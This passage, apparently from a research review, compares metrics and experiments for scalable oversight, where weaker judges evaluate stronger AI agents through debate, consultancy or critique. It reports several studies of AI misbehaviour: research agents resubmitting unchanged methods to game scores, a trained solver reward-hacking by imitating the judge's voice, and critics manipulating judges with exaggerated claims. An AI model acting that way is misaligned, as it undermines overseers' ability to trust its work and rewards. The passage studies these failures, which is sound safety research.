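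In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) arrive at much the same requirements from a different problem: how to choose a model to grade other models' answers. They recommend Youden's statistic, *a* + *r* − 1, which is 0 for guessing or a constant verdict and 1 for a perfect judge. Balanced accuracy, (*a* + *r*)/2, gives the same information on a more familiar scale.

In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable answers, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. The more lenient judge has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the answers were acceptable. The stricter judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, because that metric weights the two rates equally. Equal weights are still a choice, and a missed violation may do far more harm than a false alarm. But researchers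 can then choose the weights openly, instead of having them depend on the agent's error rate.

Leaving *q* out of the formula doesn't help much if the agent still picks its own answers. An agent that is right on 95% of 200 questions gives the judge only ten wrong answers to catch. If the judge catches six, the estimate of *r* is 60%, with a standard error of about 15 points. The ten are also honest mistakes, but an overseer may one day face an agent that knows the right answer and argues for a wrong one. Researchers therefore have to assign wrong answers and check that the agent tries hard to defend them.

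Even with assigned answers, balanced accuracy still depends on what the judge knows and how well the agent explains. Among the models that Wang and colleagues tested as judges, balanced accuracy rose with MMLU scores. The most direct way to remove these influences is to compare two protocols using the same judge, agent and questions, and report the difference.

### Low correlation is not enough

A metric needs some evidence that it measures oversight, as well as evidence that it doesn't measure capability. A coin toss is independent of capability but doesn't measure oversight. The same is true of a judge that always gives the same verdict, like the one that answers "unsafe" every time on R-Judge.

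*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from another field. It tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. In one type of case, the user has already signalled that the task is finished. Across 16 models, scores on these cases correlated on average at 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, which correlated on average at 0.83 with one another.

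The low correlation suggests a new ability, but 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the cases, and scores bunched near the bottom can weaken a correlation whatever the test measures. In a separate and more persuasive check, people preferred replies written to the benchmark's rubric over the same model's ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. The rubric evidently describes something people want, which a low correlation cannot show.

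Oversight researchers can run a similar check with judges whose quality they already know. One judge tosses a coin, one believes everything the agent argues, and one reads the source text that the others can't see. A usable metric should give the first two a score of zero and the third a high score. RMS calibration error is a good precedent because its formula leaves out accuracy, but it still increases when a model is overconfident.

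### A crossed design

To separate the effects of judge, agent and protocol, an experimenter needs every judge to meet every agent under every protocol. Suppose there are eight judges, eight agents and three protocols: consultancy with assigned answers, double consultancy (a separate case for each answer, with no exchange) and debate. Each agent argues both sides of 200 two-option questions. That makes

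8 × 8 × 3 × 200 × 2 = 76,800

judgements, plus 1,600 from the judges answering alone. This is a lot, but Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 judgements from models in their debate experiments. If the judges only read and don't ask questions, each agent can write its arguments once for all eight judges, which saves money and gives every judge identical evidence.

Carro and colleagues' design covers part of this, with one debater and many judges. They also arranged for about half of the judges to start with the correct general belief about a topic and half with the wrong one. They could then count how often debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled a judge who had been right. A full crossed design should copy that balance, because judges who mostly start out right have little room to improve.

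Double consultancy is probably the best baseline for debate, since only the exchange between debaters can explain debate's lead over it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two experts each write a five-turn argument independently, and the judge reads both in random order. The study's interactive protocols also run for up to five turns.

The panel should include some pairs in which the judge is more capable than the agent, even though such pairs don't need scalable oversight. If the agent is always stronger, weak judges will tend to face large capability gaps and strong judges small ones, which makes it hard to tell whether a protocol fails because the judge is weak or because the gap is too large.

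### A regression for the protocol gain

Let *C_J* and *C_A* be the capability scores of the judge and the agent, taken from benchmarks that share no questions with the experiment. Let *P* be 1 for debate and 0 for double consultancy. Then

score = *b*₀ + *b_J* *C_J* + *b_A* *C_A* + *b_P* *P* + *b_G* *P* (*C_A* − *C_J*) + question effect + error

The coefficients have different meanings:

- *b_J* and *b_A* measure how much better models raise the score under the baseline protocol. The protocol deserves no credit for this part.
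- *b_P* is the protocol gain when judge and agent are equally capable.
- *b_G* is the change in that gain for each unit by which the agent is ahead.

The question about oversight is whether *b_P* + *b_G*(*C_A* − *C_J*) is positive, and whether it stays positive at large gaps. For example, suppose the fitted equation, in percentage points, is

score = 55 + 6*C_J* + *C_A* + 8*P* − 2*P*(*C_A* − *C_J*)

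| | Judge's capability | Agent's capability | Double consultancy | Debate | Protocol gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% | 6 points |
| Later models | 2 | 4 | 71% | 75% | 4 points |

Debate has become less useful because the agent's lead over the judge has grown, and the gain from debate would disappear at a gap of four units. Two papers that reported only judge accuracy with debate would nevertheless show an improvement from 69% to 75%. Correlating judge accuracy with capability would also capture this improvement but not the decline in debate's usefulness.

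This equation assumes that the gain depends only on the gap, so a weak pair and a strong pair with the same gap must benefit equally. Evidence on debate makes that doubtful, since some very weak judges seem unable to follow a debate at all. Adding a term for *P* × *C_J* would let the gain change as both models improve together.

The sign of *b_G* can also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose debate raises one judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% and a better judge's from 90% to 95%. The better judge gains less in percentage points (5 versus 10) but more in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right (0.75 versus 0.44). A careful paper would report results on both scales.

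The error term should account for the fact that all the judgements use the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. Giving each question its own effect cut the standard error of a difference between models from 1.57 to 1.30 points. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, but only three did afterwards. A study that tests many oversight protocols needs the same correction.

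Judges and agents need their own effects as well. With only eight judges, *b_J* will be imprecise even if there are tens of thousands of judgements. *b_P* should be more precise, because every pair of models appears under both protocols. The data can't support every possible interaction, however. *DEPART* (2026), which models scores by language model, benchmark and language, leaves out the interaction of all three because one observation per combination isn't enough to separate it from noise. The same would apply here to an effect specific to one judge, agent, protocol and question.

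### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a metric that deals with the agent's correctness directly. Agent score difference, or ASD, measures how much better an agent does with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one:

ASD = log *p_T* − log *p_F*

Here *p_T* is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and *p_F* is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the agent argues for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If *p_T* is 0.8 and *p_F* is 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

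OpenTrust, the judge that accepts whatever the agent argues, has *p_T* = *p_F* = 1 and so an ASD of 0. How often the agent would have picked the right answer on its own doesn't affect this result, because the agent has to argue for both the right and wrong answers. ASD can also be interpreted as the extra reward an agent would get in training for telling the truth.

The logarithm has an odd side effect. A judge who hardly believes anyone, with *p_T* = 0.02 and *p_F* = 0.01, gets an ASD of 0.69, more than twice the score in the example above. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors. Their formula for it simplifies to

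ASD = 2(*p_T* − *p_F*)

which gives the distrustful judge 0.02 and the judge in the example 0.4. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, this is exactly twice Youden's statistic. It then ranks protocols in the same order as judge accuracy does when researchers assign the true and false answers equally often. ASD is therefore less of a departure from existing practice than it seems, though it is a much better choice than judge accuracy when the agent picks its own answers.

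The experiment used 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, each with a plausible wrong answer that Claude had written. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

| Protocol | ASD (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument for one side, no conversation | 1.229 |
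| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate scored highest, but most of its score reflects what the judge already knew. If the judge's two probabilities come from a single verdict and add up to 1, the judge-alone ASD of 1.235 means an average probability of about 81% for the true answer. The versions of debate in which both sides speak at once reach 85% or 86%. Debate therefore adds four or five percentage points, an uncertain estimate with only 100 questions and one judge. A more knowledgeable judge would raise the ASD both with and without debate, so only the difference between the two measures debate's contribution.

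Consultancy did strikingly badly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that conversation with the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the consultants' prompt, unlike the other agents', also told them that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

ASD rose with the agents' skill in all four versions of debate. The metric keeps more capable agents from raising the score by being correct more often, but they can still raise it by presenting evidence more skillfully. An ASD of 1.4 with one set of agents and 1.6 with a newer set would therefore not show that the debate protocol had improved.

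The trend is weak evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured skill by the score an agent could expect from the judge, averaged over the sides it might take. When copies of one model debate simultaneously, this measure and ASD are both calculated from the same probability. If the judge leans towards the truth, more confidence raises both, so part of the trend follows from how they are calculated. With five agents, the slopes are also unstable, ranging from −7.2 to 6.8 across four similar versions of consultancy. The test would be much more informative with a capability score for each agent that doesn't depend on the judge.

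### Overlap between the judge's and the agent's mistakes

A judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Goel and colleagues measure this overlap after removing the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The starting point is an older measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

*c*_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂). Two models with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance, and two with 50% accuracy would agree on 50%. If the accurate pair agrees on 91% of questions and the other pair on 75%, both pairs have an overlap of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models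 give each option.

Overlap affects oversight by models. Nine judge models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct answers, and they gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between grades and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

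Goel and colleagues found that a student's gain from weak-to-strong training correlated at −0.85 with its similarity to the teacher. Adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two weakened the correlation to −0.35, so much of the raw relationship reflected accuracy. They dropped three weak teachers whose labels made students worse on some tasks. They measured gain over the student's own starting score instead of performance gap recovered (PGR), because they argue that a student who combines its knowledge with the teacher's could beat the strong ceiling. On average, students improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the strong ceiling was 86.3% and the ceiling for combined knowledge was 89.2%.

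Overlap fails the basic test for an oversight metric, though, because it rises with capability. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, even when they compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same on two leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even after accounting for shared developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

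Low overlap isn't a sign of good oversight either. A judge who tosses a coin has no overlap with anyone beyond chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put the problem in a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

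If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In experiments with 15 open-weight models, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

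Gorbett and colleagues also offer a measurement that, unlike the other candidates, doesn't need the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This gives only a lower bound, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11% as false.

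### Safety gains with capability held in place

Chen and colleagues take a different approach in their August 2026 study of automated researchers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

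gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the model's own untrained score as the floor. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark does not improve.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. They also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The percentages are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many noisy attempts, often 150 or more. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that a monitor confirmed, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

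To count, a method also had to pass a capability check on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction-following. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix says only that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, because a method fails the check only if its score falls by more than about 11 to 13 points. However, drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance.

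The check also doesn't guard against safetywashing. It catches methods that improve safety while reducing capability, but a method that made a model better at everything would pass. That probably didn't happen here, given the IFEval results. A metric meant to be independent of capability would need to limit changes in both directions, for example by requiring each capability score to change by less than three points. Measuring a change to within three points takes about 2,000 questions per benchmark, ten times as many as GSM8K contributed, if accuracy is near 60% and the two sets of scores are independent.

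Chen and colleagues leave scalable oversight out of their study because it is hard to supervise, unlike the ten failures they study, which have public benchmarks. But the same scheme could work for oversight on questions with known answers. Researchers would train a judge or a debater, measure how much of the gap to perfect balanced accuracy the training closed, and reject any method that raised or lowered general capability.

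### Subtracting capability afterwards

The easiest option requires no new experiment. A researcher takes a panel of models, fits a line that predicts their scores on an oversight metric from their capability, and keeps the residuals, which are how far each model's score is above or below the line. Residuals have zero correlation with capability by construction, at least within that panel. They are the weakest candidate because they would pass the correlation test even if the original metric were worthless.

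Subtraction can also remove what the researcher wants to measure. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a score depends only on the trait of interest and some noise. The trait has a correlation of 0.8 with a nuisance variable that doesn't affect the score. Adjusting for that variable lowered the score's alignment with the trait from 0.973 to 0.748. If more capable models are better overseers, adjusting for capability will remove much of their oversight skill from the metric in the same way. The adjustment helped in cases where the trait and the nuisance variable pointed in opposite directions, raising alignment from 0.903 to 0.987, so residuals might still help find a weak model that is an unusually good judge.

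Subtracting capability also increases the share of noise in a metric, because it removes signal but not random error. If a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, random error that made up 10% of its original variance makes up 28% of the variance left after subtraction.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and extracted a general alignment factor. Across 19 of the models, this factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so capability accounted for about 52% of the variance. The other 48% is hard to interpret because it could reflect alignment, differences between developers, a nonlinear relationship with capability, or noise.

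Wang and colleagues tested whether safety scores, adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, still predicted how often models avoided blackmail and leaks. The adjusted correlations were 0.37 for specificity on R-Judge, 0.28 for a benchmark of resistance to injected instructions and 0.13 for AgentHarm. None was statistically significant, which would require a correlation of roughly 0.46 with about 20 models.

### The candidates compared

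The crossed design does not need this kind of subtraction, because it tests the same models with and without the protocol. The protocol gain in balanced accuracy comes closest to meeting all the requirements, and ASD comes close if researchers report it as a difference between protocols. The gain may still vary with the models, so researchers should report it with *b_G*, or at least with results for several gaps.

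| Candidate | Ignores how often the agent is right | Compares protocols on the same models and questions | Rewards both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | Informative when the agent argues for a false answer | Gives no credit for noise or constant verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy, agent picks the answer | No | Only if researchers hold them fixed | Weighted by the agent's error rate | Barely, if the agent is rarely wrong | No |
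| ASD | Yes | Only as a difference between protocols | Yes | Yes, if the agent argues in earnest | Yes |
| Protocol gain in balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with assigned answers | Yes |
| Error overlap (CAPA) | Mostly, by adjusting for accuracy | No, it compares models | No | No | No, a random judge looks ideal |
| Safety gap closed, with a capability check | Yes, if the score is balanced accuracy | Same model before and after training | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Mostly, but repeated attempts reward luck |
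| Residual after regression on capability | Only if the original metric does | No | Only if the original metric does | Only if the original metric does | No, it keeps all the noise |

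## Which oversight results hold up when model capability is held fixed?

Several experiments from 2026 change the protocol while keeping the judge, the agents and the questions the same, so their gains can't come from newer models. But a gain over a weak baseline may disappear against a stronger one.

### One critique of one answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answers a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. After rebuttals, a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the strong model defends the same answer without a critic.

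The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids. Each judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones.

| Agents / judge | Task | Agent's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
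| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairings. For the other two, the experiment was too small to reliably detect gains of less than about three to five points. Where debate helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because a judge that approves a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

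Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals didn't measurably change scores for the three pairings that had improved, and the judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Extra advice from a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit. On the code problems, it changed the score by a statistically insignificant +2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by −5.6 points for the smaller one. The gain therefore seems to come from an independent check of the answer rather than from extra text or rebuttals.

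*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the same work to mathematics. As a commenter pointed out, macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the judge is guessing, but the effect is small here. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, Elasky and colleagues calculated that random verdicts with the same approval rates would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, rose by 14.3 points.

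The mathematics results are weaker than they first appear. Debate raised balanced accuracy over consultancy by 6.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing and 5.8 for gpt-oss, with no significant gain for the smaller Qwen pairing. But consultancy was a poor baseline here, because the judges did better when they saw only the answer and no defence of it. The table compares debate with this simpler baseline:

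| Task and agents | Judge sees the answer only | Debate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.906 | +18.7 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.773 | +15.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.833 | +17.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.690 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.746 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.575 | −5.0 |

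The three large gains on code and logic remain after the change of baseline. The gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears, so it probably came from the consultant misleading the judge rather than from the critic helping the judge.

### Does the gain follow capability?

The solve rates for the original five pairings allow a rough version of the correlation test. The gain from debate has a rank correlation of −0.31 with the judge's solve rate, −0.46 with the agent's, and +0.31 with the gap between them. At face value, debate helps less when the models are stronger and more when the gap is wider.

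These numbers are only illustrative, because five pairings from two domains can't settle the question. With five points, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the two rankings would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out the Opus pairing changes the gain's correlation with the judge's solve rate from −0.31 to +0.11. Among the three code pairings, the gain rises with the solve rates of both judge and agent, for a rank correlation of +1, but three points fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

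The overall correlation is negative because the logic puzzles are harder and the gains on them happened to be large. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming tasks, but this doesn't mean Gemini is less capable. A proper test would need a capability score from other benchmarks and many more pairings in each domain.

Changing only the judge gives cleaner evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reused the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts with a stronger judge, and separately with a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to be so sceptical:

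| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

A better judge or a better prompt raises the consultancy score but hardly changes the debate score, probably because the debate score depends on the critic's ability. In all three pairings that improved, judges who saw the critique scored within three points of the critic's own score. The weaker judge with a critic also did slightly better than the stronger model judging under consultancy. Debate evidently let the weaker judge use the stronger model's ability to check an answer.

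The paper names two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the pairings that improved, the judge had checked the answer in 78–100% of the cases it judged correctly, with or without a critic. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, that rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. Both conditions failed in the two pairings that didn't improve, so the data can't establish which condition matters more.

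The paper acknowledges that these conditions are "themselves capability properties, just more specific ones than raw solve rate". The finding still holds, because the models were the same with and without the critic, but the gain depends on the particular combination of models. If the critic improves and the judge stays the same, the gain could grow until the judge can no longer follow the critique. If both improve together, the gain could shrink or stay the same.

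The judges may also have done little checking of their own. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, Elasky and colleagues report a judge recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it. Some of the drop must come from question difficulty, since questions that fool a strong critic are probably hard for the judge too. But if the judge mostly defers to the critic, the protocol depends on the critic being honest. The critics in these experiments could choose either side and had no reason to mislead the judge, so the results are little evidence of how the protocol would work with a critic that lies.

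### Human judges

Human judges are especially useful here because, unlike model judges, they don't improve with each generation of AI. If their accuracy improves with newer debaters, the cause is probably the debaters or the protocol.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 again supplied the arguments. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate about them, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). A separate group questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

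The debate group started below 50% accuracy partly because the experiment deliberately included people with false beliefs about each topic. The two groups also started ten points apart, which complicates the comparison. If some people were guessing, a group that guessed unluckily the first time would tend to do better the second time, even without a debate.

The groups were also small. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the 95% interval for accuracy after debate is about 47% to 68%, which includes chance. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy is about 9 points, with an interval of roughly −6 to +24.

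Two other groups read debates before discussing them, one with other people and one with AI models. Before the discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, though neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups, weighted by the sizes their percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate therefore probably helped people on these questions, but by closer to ten points than sixteen.

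Discussion itself added almost nothing. A reanalysis that combined people's answers by a confidence-weighted vote gave a final accuracy of 65.3%, the highest in the study. Simply combining several judges' answers may therefore help more than a longer conversation, although the experiment doesn't directly establish this.

Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 points with debate and by 7.8 with consultancy, so there is no good evidence of a protocol gain. Results for the other model judges were mixed.

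When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 judges to hold a particular belief, debate tended to entrench it. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose after debate, from 4% to 20%. The prompt asked judges both to keep to a perspective and to change their minds for good reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model interprets conflicting instructions.

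A large gap in the human result is that all the debates used the same debater, so the experiment can't show how the benefit changes as debaters become more capable. The experiment also had no double consultancy, so the benefit might come from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between debaters.

### Letting the agents resolve their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, tests a protocol in which the agents cooperate. Two expert models answer a question separately, and if they disagree, they look for the specific point that caused the disagreement. Each expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's on each of up to five turns. A judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

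The study used 620 questions from three very difficult exams, and on each question exactly one of the two experts was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
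| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The more accurate expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beats debate by 12.9 points with the same judges, experts and questions, and the difference is significant in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, expert pair and exam. But debate is a weak baseline here, because it scores slightly below the 50% that a judge would get by picking at random between the two experts, one of whom is always right. Double consultancy also beats debate, so the adversarial exchange seems to have made the judges less accurate.

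Always taking the answer of the better expert in each pair, Claude Sonnet 4 in one and Kimi K2 Thinking in the other, would have scored 2.5 points higher overall than disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution scored 2.7 points higher than the better expert for the GLM and Kimi pair, but 7.9 points lower for the pair with Claude Sonnet 4. An overseer might not know in advance which expert is better on a given subject, though general benchmarks would usually give a fair idea.

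The judge contributed almost nothing to the result. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore behaves much like OpenTrust, as the paper's theory assumes, and would nearly always accept a false answer if two experts agreed on it. The researchers assume that the experts are generally honest, and the protocol offers little protection if they aren't.

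They also report that the protocol helps weak judges most. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. The ranking of the judges is shaky, however, because it depends on how well each judge does alone on each exam. On GPQA, one of the exams, Gemma ranked above GPT-4o-mini because it answered just two more of the 126 questions correctly, yet it gained more from the new protocol (15.9 points compared with 3.6). The second pair of experts can't show whether weaker judges gain more, because the judges' abilities hardly differed on those questions.

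A simpler reading is that disagreement resolution helps when the judge would otherwise do badly because it mostly bypasses the judge. The protocol's score would then barely depend on the judge's capability, but only because it depends on the experts' capability instead.

### Debate as a training method

Debate was originally meant for training models, but most debate experiments leave the agents unchanged. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests debate as a training method on competition-style mathematics. The baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model reads a solution and its verdict is the reward. In the debate version, a critic first attacks the solution, and the critic's reward rises when the solver's falls. Both versions start from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and use the weaker Gemini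 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Another run, trained on correct answers, serves as the ceiling.

The baseline soon learned reward hacking, getting high rewards without doing the task well. The solver began to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy plateaued.

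The paper scores the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts. It measures how well the judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones, not how often the solver is right. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Since both used the same judge, this is fairly direct evidence that the debate protocol protected the judge.

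The headline figure is a PGR of 45%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling, so

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This uses the baseline model's score as the floor, whereas PGR normally uses the weak supervisor's own score. With the judge's score of 66.7% from solving the problems itself as the floor, the PGR would be about 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for the baseline. The baseline model's score is the stricter floor and the better choice, because it credits debate only with what it adds to ordinary training.

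But the gap between baseline and ceiling is less than five points, so the PGR of 45% is imprecise. The error margins for the three accuracies imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.74, and the true interval is wider because this calculation treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. There were also only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one ceiling run. The lasting difference in how well the judge discriminates is more convincing than the PGR.

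The comparison controlled for capability fairly well, but the training differed. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. At any step, the solver had therefore faced less pressure to exploit the judge. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same amount of solver training would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

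The critic also learned to exploit the judge. The team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy collapsed in early runs that had no limit on critique length. The final experiments limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and the critic still tried using capital letters and claiming "catastrophic" flaws. The researchers accept a dishonest critic if the solver ends up correct, because they would deploy only the solver. A word limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge could also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

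*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen model by debate, again on mathematics and with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to learn about solving or criticising. In a second version, the judge was the same model as the debaters, and debate no longer clearly outperformed training with a judge alone. In the Qwen code experiment, too, a critic helped less when the judge was stronger.

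### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated debate training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker Qwen model scored the results. The researchers then simulated a solver that draws *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one that the judge likes best. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, the chance that the solver picks it is

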